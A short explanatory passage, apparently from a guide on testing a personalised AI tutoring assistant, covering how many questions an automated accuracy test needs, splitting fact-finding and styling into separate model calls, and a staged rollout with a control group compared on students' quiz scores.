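The accuracy test may need more questions than a developer expects. If the profile turns 5 per cent of answers from right to wrong and 4 per cent from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 1 point. Measuring that fall to within half a point takes about 14,000 questions, so software has to do the marking.

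Suppose the system passes every test except accuracy, because the model skips calculations to keep the nurse's answers short. Using one model call to work out the facts and a second to adjust the style could fix this. The developer would then have to repeat the other tests, because the second call might remove a warning or the detail the student wanted.

The first release should go to a small share of users, with a matching group that gets the same assistant without personalisation. The developer can then compare the two groups on outcomes such as students' quiz scores, not only on ratings. If personalised explanations get higher ratings from students but don't improve their scores, the developer shouldn't give those ratings more weight in the reward.
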